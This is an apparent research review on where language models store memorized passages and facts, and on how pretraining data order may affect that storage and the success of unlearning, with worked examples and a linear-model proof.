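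Eichin and colleagues infer that repeated text needs its repetitions because each new copy restores what other text has overwritten, while recollected passages occupy directions that other updates mostly leave unchanged. This is an interpretation of the alignments, since they didn't vary the number of repetitions. It fits Hubble, where memorization of inserted passages weakened once the insertions stopped. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they memorize more.

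Lower layers were also the most involved in learning the passages. Sensitivity and self-alignment were both highest there throughout training. Among component types, self-alignment was strongest in the MLPs, at roughly twice the level of the controls.

Since the researchers inserted the same passages at every checkpoint, these measurements provide some evidence about timing. Most of the patterns had settled by about step 20,000, which suggests that moving a passage from step 30,000 to step 100,000 would not make the model store it in very different layers. The evidence is weak because the model had already learned many of the passages by then.

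The same measurements helped predict which passages the model would memorize. At step 10,000, a linear classifier given only the loss was right for 84.4% of the 128 passages. Adding the decomposition raised this to 90.6%, a gain of only eight passages. The gain was larger for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, from 77.3% to 88.3%. A developer could use these predictions to re-examine texts while most of the training run remains.

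### Setting the parameters to zero

To test whether the decomposition had correctly located the memorized text, Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much training on the 64 memorized passages had lowered the loss on those same passages through each parameter, summed over all checkpoints up to and including a given one. They then set the top-ranked parameters to zero in the finished model. They excluded token embeddings from the ranking because, when these were included, the model's general predictions broke down along with its recall.

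Zeroing 0.02% of the eligible parameters, chosen using only the ranking available at step 2,000, brought the number of passages the model could recite close to zero. With rankings from later in training, 0.002% was enough. The paper labels these amounts "top-K%" but writes them as fractions, 0.0002 and 0.00002. In the 1-billion-parameter model, which has about 800 million parameters outside its embeddings, they correspond to roughly 160,000 and 16,000 parameters. The smaller ablations changed the loss on control passages by less than 0.1, and only the largest ones broke the model. The researchers found a workable setting for every model they show, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

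This is strong evidence that verbatim recall depends on very few parameters, but weaker evidence that the text is gone, partly because exact recall is easy to break. If an ablation left each token with an independent 90% chance of being right, the model would correctly complete only about 3% of 32-token passages. Even before ablation, Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

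Most of the deleted parameters were in the attention layers, although the learning signal was strongest in the MLPs. This may be because an MLP spreads its contribution over many parameters, so the total can be large even if no single parameter ranks near the top.

At step 2,000 the model had probably not read most of the memorized passages, so the parameters chosen then could not yet have stored them. Either training later stored the passages where the simulated updates would have put them, or the model uses these parameters to recite text in general.

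Some evidence suggests that memorized passages rely on shared parts of the network. Recited passages pushed the lower attention layers in similar directions, especially during the first 20,000 steps. Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected passages intact, while the loss on controls rose by about 0.25. No single head tested had this effect in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

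Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, had already found such a head in GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. It attends mainly to rare, distinctive words, which matter a great deal for recall. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation began shortened the correct continuation by 45 of its 50 tokens. The head therefore seems to help the model recognize which passage it is reading. Deleting it could stop the model from retrieving a passage without erasing the stored text.

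An attacker with the weights could perhaps train the model to produce the passage another way. Eichin and colleagues did not run a relearning test, and they say the effect of their ablations on robustness is unclear. They also studied only verbatim text. Removing knowledge of how to make a pathogen is much harder than making a model misquote a paragraph, because the model has to fail at every wording of a question.

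### The dispute over which layers hold facts

Findings about where models store facts are less consistent than those about verbatim text. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) reviews the disagreement. Dai and colleagues found the neurons for facts mostly in the top layers of BERT, an early transformer. Meng and colleagues edited facts most successfully in early and middle layers. Geva and colleagues traced facts to the lower MLPs, and Haviv and colleagues found that models retrieve facts in early layers and become more confident in later ones. Researchers had usually thought that in image classifiers, early layers learn general features and the deepest layers memorize exceptions.

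Dankers and Titov tested that view on language by fine-tuning four small 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which the models could learn only by memorizing. Then they replaced layers with the corresponding layers of a model trained on the correct labels and checked whether the wrong answers disappeared.

Replacing one layer rarely undid more than 15% of the memorization. For the two tasks examined most closely, undoing all of it took seven to ten layers. Early layers mattered most overall, as in Pythia, but the better a model generalized on a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorizing the exceptions. These models were fine-tuned on data with artificial errors, so the results don't contradict those from Pythia. They show that the kind of material can change the depth at which a model memorizes, even with the same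 architecture.

The measurement method can also change the answer. Dankers and Titov ran a check in which only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right ones almost every time. Measuring gradients ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, and for the Pythia model it was barely better than guessing. The Pythia decomposition also relies on gradients, though in a more elaborate way, so its map of the layers needs support from the ablations, which only partly agree with it.

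*Guess or Recall?* looked for memory only in attention weights, and much of the work on facts looks only in MLPs, so it isn't surprising that each kind of study locates memory in the component it measured.

A newer experiment suggests that there is no single layer where memorized text settles, even within one model and one dataset. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented authors, and trained a second copy without some of those authors. While the second copy was processing a question about a missing author, they replaced its activations at one layer, for the latest token, with those of the first copy. This raised its accuracy on the missing answers from 0.61 to 1.00. So the first copy's activations already determined the answer at some intermediate layer, and the remaining layers only had to turn it into a word.

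That layer, which is a location in the activations rather than the parameters, varied widely from one answer to the next. If different facts settle at different depths, an experiment on data order has to compare the same facts across models. Otherwise, a difference between the facts could be mistaken for an effect of data order.

### Whether location guides removal

Two papers from 2023 challenged the idea that locating a memory in a model helps to change it. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where they could overwrite facts in GPT-J, so they tried other goals, including erasing facts. Across all the goals and editing methods, the tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success.

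One reason is that Hase and colleagues' main editing method averaged more than 96% success at every layer they tested except the last. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. An edit in one layer can then override what the others contribute.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether localization methods find the parameters that store memorized text. They planted sentences in a random 1% of a model's MLP neurons, then had five methods each pick the 1% that seemed most responsible for those sentences. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best method found about 40% of the neurons holding the planted sentences, compared with 1% for random guessing.

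They also dropped neurons to erase passages the model had memorized in pretraining. Dropping the best-scoring 0.5% of neurons cut accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, but it also cut accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. The damage often affected related text. For example, deleting one postal address harmed others. In GPT-2 XL, dropping neurons across many layers erased far more than dropping the same number in nearly any single layer. The exception was the lowest layer they tested, where the deletion harmed all the memorized passages.

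The Pythia ablations are more specific, at least by their own measure, and they include attention layers, which Chang and colleagues left out. But they remove 64 passages at once and check for damage on text the model hadn't memorized, so they don't show that deleting one passage would leave other memorized passages intact.

Later work has partly answered both challenges. In *LACUNA*, SimNPO came closest to the planted parameters of any ordinary method, though it did barely better than chance. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't try to locate anything. The two methods that first choose where to intervene scored no better. A method can therefore make a model stop answering without finding the stored knowledge.

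Researchers still disagree about whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to remove it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented authors. When training on the facts they would later remove, they updated only a random 10% of the columns of the MLPs' output matrices, so they knew where those facts were stored. They then tried to unlearn the facts by changing either those columns or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, using the true location gave no reliable advantage in the trade-off between forgetting and retention (every p-value was above 0.3).

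They also tried training the MLP outputs directly to match those of a model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong 10% worked about as well as the right 10%. This supports the idea that many different parameter changes can produce the same behaviour.

Knowing the true location did help in *LACUNA*, but the two experiments measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention right after unlearning. On forgetting at that point, the SimNPO models in *LACUNA* were nearly as good as those unlearned at the true location. The advantage of the true location was clearest later, when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other personal data and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked.

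So location may matter little for stopping a model from producing the knowledge and more for keeping the knowledge from coming back. The evidence for the second claim isn't conclusive, because *LACUNA* compared its informed method with different algorithms rather than with the same algorithm confined to a wrong region of the same size. Lee and colleagues made that comparison but did not then try to recover the knowledge. Making the same comparison and then attempting recovery would be a fairly easy way to settle the matter.

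*LACUNA* also kept the forget set and the retain set in separate parameters, so changes confined to the forget set's parameters could not directly overwrite the retained profiles. Ordinary training does not separate data this way. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers might do better to confine sensitive text to chosen parameters during training, an approach covered in a later section.

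Other work supports the distinction between storing a fact and retrieving it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues found that the usual unlearning methods barely change the MLP vectors that encode a concept, whereas ablating those vectors removes the knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues proposed editing the MLPs that look a fact up instead of the later components that extract it, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still stored. They also found that unlearning results differed starkly depending on the localization method used to choose the components.

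*TULIP* partly answers the GPT-J result, because its unlearning method chooses the layer separately for each input. On a test that removed 5% of the invented authors, the method scored 0.89 for resemblance to a model that had never seen them, compared with 0.14 for RMU at one fixed layer. Both methods kept the same general performance. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to this per-input choice. However, the method updates every layer up to the chosen one, so its success doesn't mean that the fact was stored in that layer.

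Hazardous knowledge seems to be much less concentrated than verbatim text. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They swapped activations between hazardous questions and matched harmless ones to find which parts of a model affect the answers. The most important 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in the other two models, with the rest spread thinly over the other components.

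Changing 1% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, chosen in this way, lowered its average score from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of its general performance. Changing 5% lowered the score only slightly further, to 38.8%, and kept 91.8% of general performance. Guessing would score 25%. In Pythia, by comparison, zeroing 0.002% of the eligible parameters was enough to stop verbatim recall. The interventions differ, so the ratio means little, but the gap is very large. A data order that moved hazardous knowledge to other layers would probably help a developer little unless it also concentrated that knowledge or separated it from useful knowledge.

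Das and Roy found that targeted changes harmed general performance less than changing the whole network. At a similar level of forgetting, their full method kept 95.8% of general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent on all parameters. The method also slowed recovery when they fine-tuned the models on the removed subject, but enough fine-tuning restored part of the knowledge.

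## Does a different data order put the same knowledge in a different place?

None of the studies covered here tests this directly. Some studies trained models on the same data in different orders, and others identified which layers hold a fact, but none located the same fact in two models that differ only in the order of their pretraining data.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data equally well but compute their answers in different ways. Something other than the content of the data must determine which setting training reaches. Data order, which affects the sequence of updates, is one candidate, and the random starting weights are another. However, all the likely settings might store a given fact in the same layers.

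### The experiment that would answer the question

Suppose experimenters start two models from the same random weights and train them on exactly the same documents. One model gets the documents shuffled, and the other gets all the virology in the last tenth of the run. The learning rate stays constant, so that late text doesn't also get smaller steps. The experimenters then choose facts that both models know equally well. For each layer, they damage the weights and measure how much worse the model does on a fact, beyond how much worse it does on unrelated text. Dividing each layer's excess damage by the total gives shares $p_\ell$ that add up to 1. One way to score the difference in location between models $M$ and $M'$ is

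$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_\ell \left| p_\ell(M) - p_\ell(M') \right|$$

$D$ is 0 if the shares match and 1 if the models use entirely different layers. With three layers and shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one model and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the other, $D$ is 0.4. That would be strong evidence that data order matters if two models trained in the same order from different seeds typically differed by 0.05, but no evidence if they typically differed by 0.4. The whole comparison therefore has to be run over several seeds.

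The score compares layers because a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A developer would also want to know how concentrated the fact is, meaning how many parameters must be removed before the model loses it. Data order could change that without changing which layer stores the fact.

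The Hubble timing models come close to this design because they were trained on the same inserted passages during different parts of pretraining. But the researchers measured only how well each model retained the passages, and the model trained on them in the first quarter had lost them by the end, so there is little left in that model to locate.

### Curricula in pretraining

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, changed only the order of pretraining data. They split the Pile, a public text collection, into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens. The samples were either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people usually learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. A smaller comparison at 1 billion parameters covered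 only random order and the verb score.

To compare how training progressed under the four orders, they described each checkpoint of the smallest model with 14 statistics of its weights and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few phases and estimates how training moves between phases. Training went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders and differed mainly in how long it spent in each.

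Some differences did appear in small models. Random order gave noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, it also distorted the output layer late in training, so that a few directions dominated the matrix that produces the token probabilities. These differences had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters and remained small at 1 billion.

These results reveal little about where knowledge is stored, because the 14 statistics summarize the weights in bulk. Two models could match on all of them and still keep a fact in different layers. The shrinking gaps are weak evidence that order would have less effect in a large model, but they concern the stability of training, and storage might not follow the same trend. Order also affected some specific behaviours. The verb curriculum raised accuracy on one type of *wh*-question by about 9 percentage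 points on average, while the frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on phrases like "at most" by about 14.

The frequency curriculum sorted the text by vocabulary, which also sorted it by source. More of the code came early, more of the biomedical abstracts near the middle and more of the general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't separate the effect of word difficulty from the effect of training on much of the code before much of the medicine. But grouping text by subject is close to what a developer would do on purpose with hazardous knowledge, so locating some biomedical facts in the frequency-sorted and shuffled models would approximate the experiment described above. The two smallest model sizes have three seeds per order, although models that small may not have learned many biomedical facts.

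Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) looked at individual layers in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*. They trained eight-layer models with 65 million parameters on 10 million sentences of Italian Wikipedia, about 240 million tokens. Some models followed the GPT-2 design, which predicts the next token. Others followed BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The curricula sorted sentences by length or by one of two readability scores, Gulpease and Read-IT, in ascending or descending order.

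For each design, they trained 30 baseline models on five random orders and the reverse of each, from three sets of starting weights. These models provide the baseline a location experiment needs by showing how much models vary when the order follows no pattern.

At every layer, the researchers trained linear probes to predict 60 properties of a sentence, such as its length or its share of pronouns. Averaged over the properties, the probes worked best in the middle layers for both designs. The differences they report between orders are in how high the probes scored, rather than in which layers they scored best. For example, starting with the longest or least readable sentences gave lower scores in both designs, while both Read-IT orders matched the random baseline. The lasting gains were in properties related to the sorting score. Gulpease depends partly on word length, and models trained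 in either Gulpease order encoded word length better than all the others, by about 0.1 in rank correlation.

These averages could hide a change of location. The layer-by-layer summary combines all 60 properties, and the comparison of single properties combines the layers. If a property moved from the third layer to the fifth without becoming harder to read, the move would not show up in either.

The researchers also measured how evenly the activations spread over the available directions. In the BERT-style models, sorting by length or Gulpease made the spread less even in most layers. The effect was similar but weaker in the GPT-2-style models. So data order seems to have changed the activations throughout the network rather than at one depth.

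This is the pretraining comparison most relevant to where knowledge is stored, because it varies the data order, repeats training with different seeds and takes measurements by layer. But it measures properties of sentences rather than knowledge of facts, and it reads them from activations without testing which weights matter. The models also saw every sentence three times, once in each pass through the data. Large models see most documents far fewer times, so order could matter more for them.

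Studies of fine-tuning curricula provide even less evidence about where knowledge is stored, though they show that order can greatly affect behaviour. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a set of school-level problems was 70.9% when the problems with the most reasoning steps came first, 60.4% when they came last, and 62.5% in random order. No single direction was best for every model and task.

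Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for this kind of inconsistency. They compare how much a step on hard problems lowers the loss on easy ones with how much a step on the easy ones would:

$$\mathrm{Re}(\text{easy}, \text{hard}) = \frac{g_{\text{easy}} \cdot g_{\text{hard}}}{g_{\text{easy}} \cdot g_{\text{easy}}}$$

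For Sudoku this ratio was high, so ending training on hard puzzles maintained the model's skill on easy ones, and easy-to-hard order beat random order. For programming the ratio was much lower, and random order worked better. The ratio sums contributions from all the parameters, so it can't show whether easy and hard problems rely on the same layers.

### A trace of order in the activations

Data order can change the activations a fact produces even if it doesn't change where the fact is stored. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on facts about 16,000 historical figures. Each figure appeared in only one stage, under an invented alias, so the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. The learning rate was constant, so early and late stages differed in timing but not in step size.

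The researchers then asked the model about each alias with a question it had not seen in training. They averaged the last-token activations in layer 13 of 16 for each training stage. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished people from the first and last stages with more than 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training.

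The line seems to reflect how recently the model saw something. Training again on one earlier stage moved that stage's average to the recent end. Training longer on a stage also moved its average in that direction, so the amount of training matters too. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because after 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first stage from the last with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

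The probe might be detecting something simpler, such as the model's greater confidence about recent facts. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on subsets in which early and late examples matched on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size. In a separate test, they matched seven statistics of the model's output, including its uncertainty. In each test, matching lowered accuracy more than randomly discarding the same number of examples did, but only at two of the last ten token positions. Measures based on longer generated answers explained a few more percentage points. The probes fell to chance, as they should, on a model trained on mixed data from the start.

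These controls make a real trace of training order likely, but they don't show that facts from different stages are stored in different places. The activations at layer 13 include what every earlier layer has added. Suppose all six stages stored their facts in the same MLP matrix in layer 5, and the later facts produced vectors pointing slightly further in one direction. A probe could then sort the facts by age, even though deleting that matrix would remove old and new facts alike. The trace is also small. The plane that best separates the six averages accounts for only 1.13% of the variation between individual examples.

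To find where the facts are stored, the researchers would have had to delete weights and check whether the model lost the facts from one training stage but kept those from another. Their result does show that an effect of data order can persist through a good deal of shuffled training, at least in fine-tuning. They suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, because separate fine-tuning runs produced nearly parallel lines. It is unknown whether the direction also records the order of pretraining data.

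### Facts before their implications

An experiment on inference comes closer to showing that order affects how a model stores knowledge. A model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can often work out that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied which layers this inference requires and when a model learns to make it.

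They first fine-tuned OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, on two kinds of fact. A residence fact supplies the first step of an inference by linking John Doe to Tokyo. The model has already learned the second step, which links Tokyo to Japanese. A mayor fact, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", instead supplies the second step. To name the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple, the model must first identify the city as Tokyo.

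The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so training could not change them. They scored each model by where it ranked the right answer among the possible answers. A score of 0 meant the right answer always came first, and a model that had learned nothing scored about 9.

| Question about | No layers frozen | First 24 frozen | Last 8 frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
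| Residence fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
| Implication of the residence fact | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.10 | 9.25 |
| Mayor fact | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| Implication of the mayor fact | 1.80 | 0.50 | 6.60 | 9.50 |

The model could learn to recall a new fact with either group of layers frozen, but whether it could draw inferences from the fact depended on which layers it had used to learn it. The model does the first step of a two-step inference in its early and middle layers and the second in its late layers. If it stores John Doe's city only in the last eight layers, it retrieves "Tokyo" too late to look up the language spoken there.

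These interventions concern weights, so they are direct evidence about location, though only for fine-tuning and for one order. They also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact in both groups of layers, so erasing only the late copy might stop some inferences and leave others working. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a later localization study, also found two routes to a fine-tuned fact. In one, the model adds the information while processing the person's name. In the other, it recalls the information at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route alone was enough. That study also did not vary the order of training.

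Feng and colleagues varied the order in a separate experiment. They assigned a random animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They then briefly continued pretraining three versions of the model on "dax" facts and their "wug" implications for 80 people. One version got all the facts first, another got all the implications first, and the third got them mixed. Each version then learned "dax" facts about new people, and the researchers tested whether it could infer the matching "wug" implications.

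All three versions learned the training sentences, but the one trained on the implications first was much worse at drawing the inference for new people. The same pattern appeared in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. According to the researchers, a model that has already learned where John Doe lives can learn the implication by learning to use that fact. If the implication comes first, the model has nothing to derive it from, so it memorizes "John Doe" and "tiger" as a separate pair.

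There is another possible explanation. The implications-first model spent the last part of its training on facts alone, so it might just have got out of practice with "wug" sentences. A second test makes this unlikely to be the whole story. The researchers took the change in weights from the implication phase of the facts-first run and added it to a model that had learned different cities for the same people:

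$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,\text{Impl}} - W_F)$$

$F$ stands for the original facts and $F'$ for the altered ones. The grafted model mostly gave the animals that matched the new cities, and its average rank for them improved from 9.13 to 1.13. If the implication phase had only taught the model which person goes with which animal, the grafted model would have given the old animals. In a control experiment, grafting the change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts left the rank at 8.38, even though no later training on facts had interfered with the change.

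The facts-first run also involved some memorization, since the graft carried over part of the original pairings there too. Still, data order changed how much of the implication the model computed from another fact and how much it stored as a separate association. This could matter for removal, because deleting a fact should also remove a dangerous conclusion that the model derives from it, whereas a conclusion memorized separately would have to be deleted as well. Feng and colleagues did not test this by deletion or compare which layers held the facts in the three orders. An obvious next step would be to run their layer measurements on those three models.

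Putting facts first doesn't guarantee that a model can use them. In an earlier experiment, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) pretrained models on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people. The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but could answer practically no questions about the other half. Adding varied versions of the biographies to pretraining helped, so the form in which a model reads a fact matters as well as the timing.

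*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) suggests that a fact's state inside the model when related training begins is what matters. It distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recall. How well a linear probe could read a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether it would be active than how well the model recalled it. This fits the idea that new training builds on whatever the model can already use. The study did not manipulate order, so it can't show that training on a fact earlier makes it more usable.

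### Strength and the number of neurons in use

Order can also change how strongly a network represents something, which is easy to mistake for a change of location. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output.

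Order was part of the reason, since networks learn the easy property sooner. When the researchers trained networks on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property stayed ahead. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard property in more ways, using different intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern among the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard property first.

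These networks are tiny and the measurements come from one layer, so the results don't show where a language model stores facts. They do show how a location experiment could go wrong. If a model is trained on virology early and therefore represents it more strongly, a probe might find it in more layers than in a model trained on it late, even if both use the same weights and answer equally well. The experimenters would have to damage weights to rule this out. Strength may also matter for removal, because a much smaller push to the activations during use was enough to flip the network's answer about the weakly represented property. But the push didn't change the weights, which still held what the network had learned.

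The best reason to expect timing to affect storage itself comes from measurements of how many neurons a model uses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, treat each column of an MLP's output matrix as a unit of memory. They ran checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 2,000 training sequences and recorded how strongly each hidden unit used its column, on average. Dividing by the total turns these averages into shares $q_i$, and the knowledge entropy of a layer with $m$ units is

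$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i$$

Four units with equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four units. If one unit takes 70% and the others take 10% each, the entropy falls to 0.94. In both OLMo models, knowledge entropy fell steadily over pretraining in every layer, with the largest drop in the last layer.

Kim and colleagues then took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained each on biomedical abstracts, with 130 paragraphs about invented subjects mixed in. Later checkpoints learned the invented facts less well and forgot more of what they had known. The researchers think that new facts keep overwriting the same few active units. In support of this, making inactive units more active in a late checkpoint improved both learning and retention, though not to the level of an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy. Late checkpoints had also been training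 at a lower learning rate, so raising it again was a bigger change for them, which could account for some of the extra forgetting.

On this view, a fact learned late in training should be stored in fewer units than the same fact learned early, which might make it easier to remove. But knowledge entropy doesn't measure where any particular fact is stored, because it averages over all the text first. Suppose a layer has four units and the text covers four equally common topics. Entropy is at its maximum whether every topic uses all four units equally or each topic uses a different unit, yet a topic would be very hard to delete in the first case and easy in the second. A fall in entropy could therefore mean that a few general-purpose units have become more active, with no change in how the model stores specialized facts.

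The experiment also followed each OLMo model through a single data order. The Pythia memorization results give some reason to doubt that a second order would move facts between layers, since the pattern of layers involved in learning a passage had mostly settled by about step 20,000. A second order could still change how many units the model uses within each layer. A test would give the same virology text to one model early in training and to another late, match the two models' knowledge of it, and count how many units must be removed from each before that knowledge is lost.

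## Does the order of training stages change the result of unlearning?

Data order can affect unlearning even if it doesn't change which layer stores a fact. The most direct evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to every copy. The copies forgot at very different speeds and lost different amounts of their other abilities. The researchers also proved that, for linear models, gradient ascent on a forget set makes two models diverge if they learned the same data in opposite orders.

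### Two linear models trained in opposite orders

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a parameter and adds up the results. The proof concerns models with more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. Each training stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage left, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$, and minimizes

$$\|X\theta - y\|^2 + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

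where $X$ holds the inputs and $y$ the correct outputs. The first part is the squared error on the new data. The other part, weighted by $\mu$, keeps the parameters close to where they were.

One model starts at zero, trains on dataset A and then on B, and ends at $\theta_{AB}$. Another trains on B and then on A, and ends at $\theta_{BA}$. Both then unlearn a forget set of $k$ examples, with inputs $X_U$ and outputs $y_U$, by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$:

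$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{2\eta}{k}\, X_U^\top (X_U\theta_t - y_U)$$

The outputs $y_U$ are the same for both models, so they cancel when we subtract one model's update from the other's. Let $\Delta\theta_t$ be the difference between the models after $t$ steps, and let $M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U$. Then

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Any part of the initial difference that lies in the directions of the forget-set inputs grows exponentially, and the rest never changes. Yu and colleagues prove that if the data come from continuous distributions, the two orders leave some difference in the growing directions with probability one. The order would make no difference if every input in A were at right angles to every input in B, because then neither stage would disturb what the other had taught.

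The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. After enough steps,

$$d\left(\theta_{AB}^{(t)}, \theta_{BA}^{(t)}\right) \ge \frac{\sigma^2\,\|P\,\Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here $d$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs. $P\,\Delta\theta_0$ is the part of the models' initial difference that lies in the forget-set directions, $\sigma$ measures how strongly predictions on the test inputs respond to changes in those directions, and $\rho$ is the average growth rate in those directions. $\sigma$, $\rho$ and the size of $P\,\Delta\theta_0$ are all positive. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the bound grows about 38-fold in ten steps.

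Retrain equivalence requires both models to be within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model. If both were, the distance between them would be at most $4\varepsilon$. Once the lower bound on that distance exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of them must be outside the tolerance.

Order matters in this argument only because it creates an initial difference between the models, which unlearning then amplifies. The formula for $\Delta\theta_t$ holds for any two linear models, whatever made them different. The exponential growth comes from gradient ascent, which has no stopping point on a squared error. Developers stop long before the model stops working, so the divergence matters in practice only if it appears within the first few updates.

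### An example with two parameters

Let A be a single example with input $(1, 0)$ and correct output 1, and B a single example with input $(1, 1)$ and correct output 0. Suppose each stage fits its example exactly while changing the parameters as little as possible. The training rule above does this as $\mu$ approaches zero.

In the order AB, training on A moves the parameters from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. The model now predicts 1 for B instead of the correct 0, so training on B subtracts 0.5 from each parameter and ends at $(0.5, -0.5)$. In the order BA, the starting parameters already fit B, so training on B changes nothing, and training on A then moves the parameters to $(1, 0)$.

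We then unlearn A by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1. The error on A is $\theta_1 - 1$, where $\theta_1$ is the first parameter, and each step multiplies this error by 1.2. The AB model starts with an error of −0.5 because training on B undid half of what the model had learned from A. The BA model has no error on A, so its gradient is zero and unlearning doesn't change it.

| Steps of unlearning | AB model | BA model | Retrained on B alone |
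|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, −0.50) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (−0.04, −0.50) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 10 | (−2.10, −0.50) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

After four steps the AB model predicts −0.04 for A and −0.54 for B, while the retrained model predicts 0 for both. The prediction for B is off because gradient ascent on A can't change the second parameter. So stopping at the best step for A still leaves an effect of training order on B, and by the tenth step the model has gone far past the target.

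The BA model is an extreme case of the recency effect, the finding that local unlearning is usually slowest right after the model learns the forget set. A language model's gradient would rarely be exactly zero, so we can't infer from this example alone how large the effect is in language models.

### Moving one stage through a fine-tuning run

For the language-model experiments, Yu and colleagues used three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each went through four stages of fine-tuning:

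- 4,000 general instructions with responses
- 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, from a dataset called TOFU
- 8,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- the forget set, 4,500 examples of a set of response behaviours, in which the model learned to open its replies to certain questions with a stock phrase

Every version trained on the instructions, then the invented authors, then the mathematics. The forget set came before these three stages, after them or in either of the gaps between them. Without the forget set, all four versions would have gone through the same stages in the same order, so they share one retrained model as their target. Normally, each order of the retained data has its own target.

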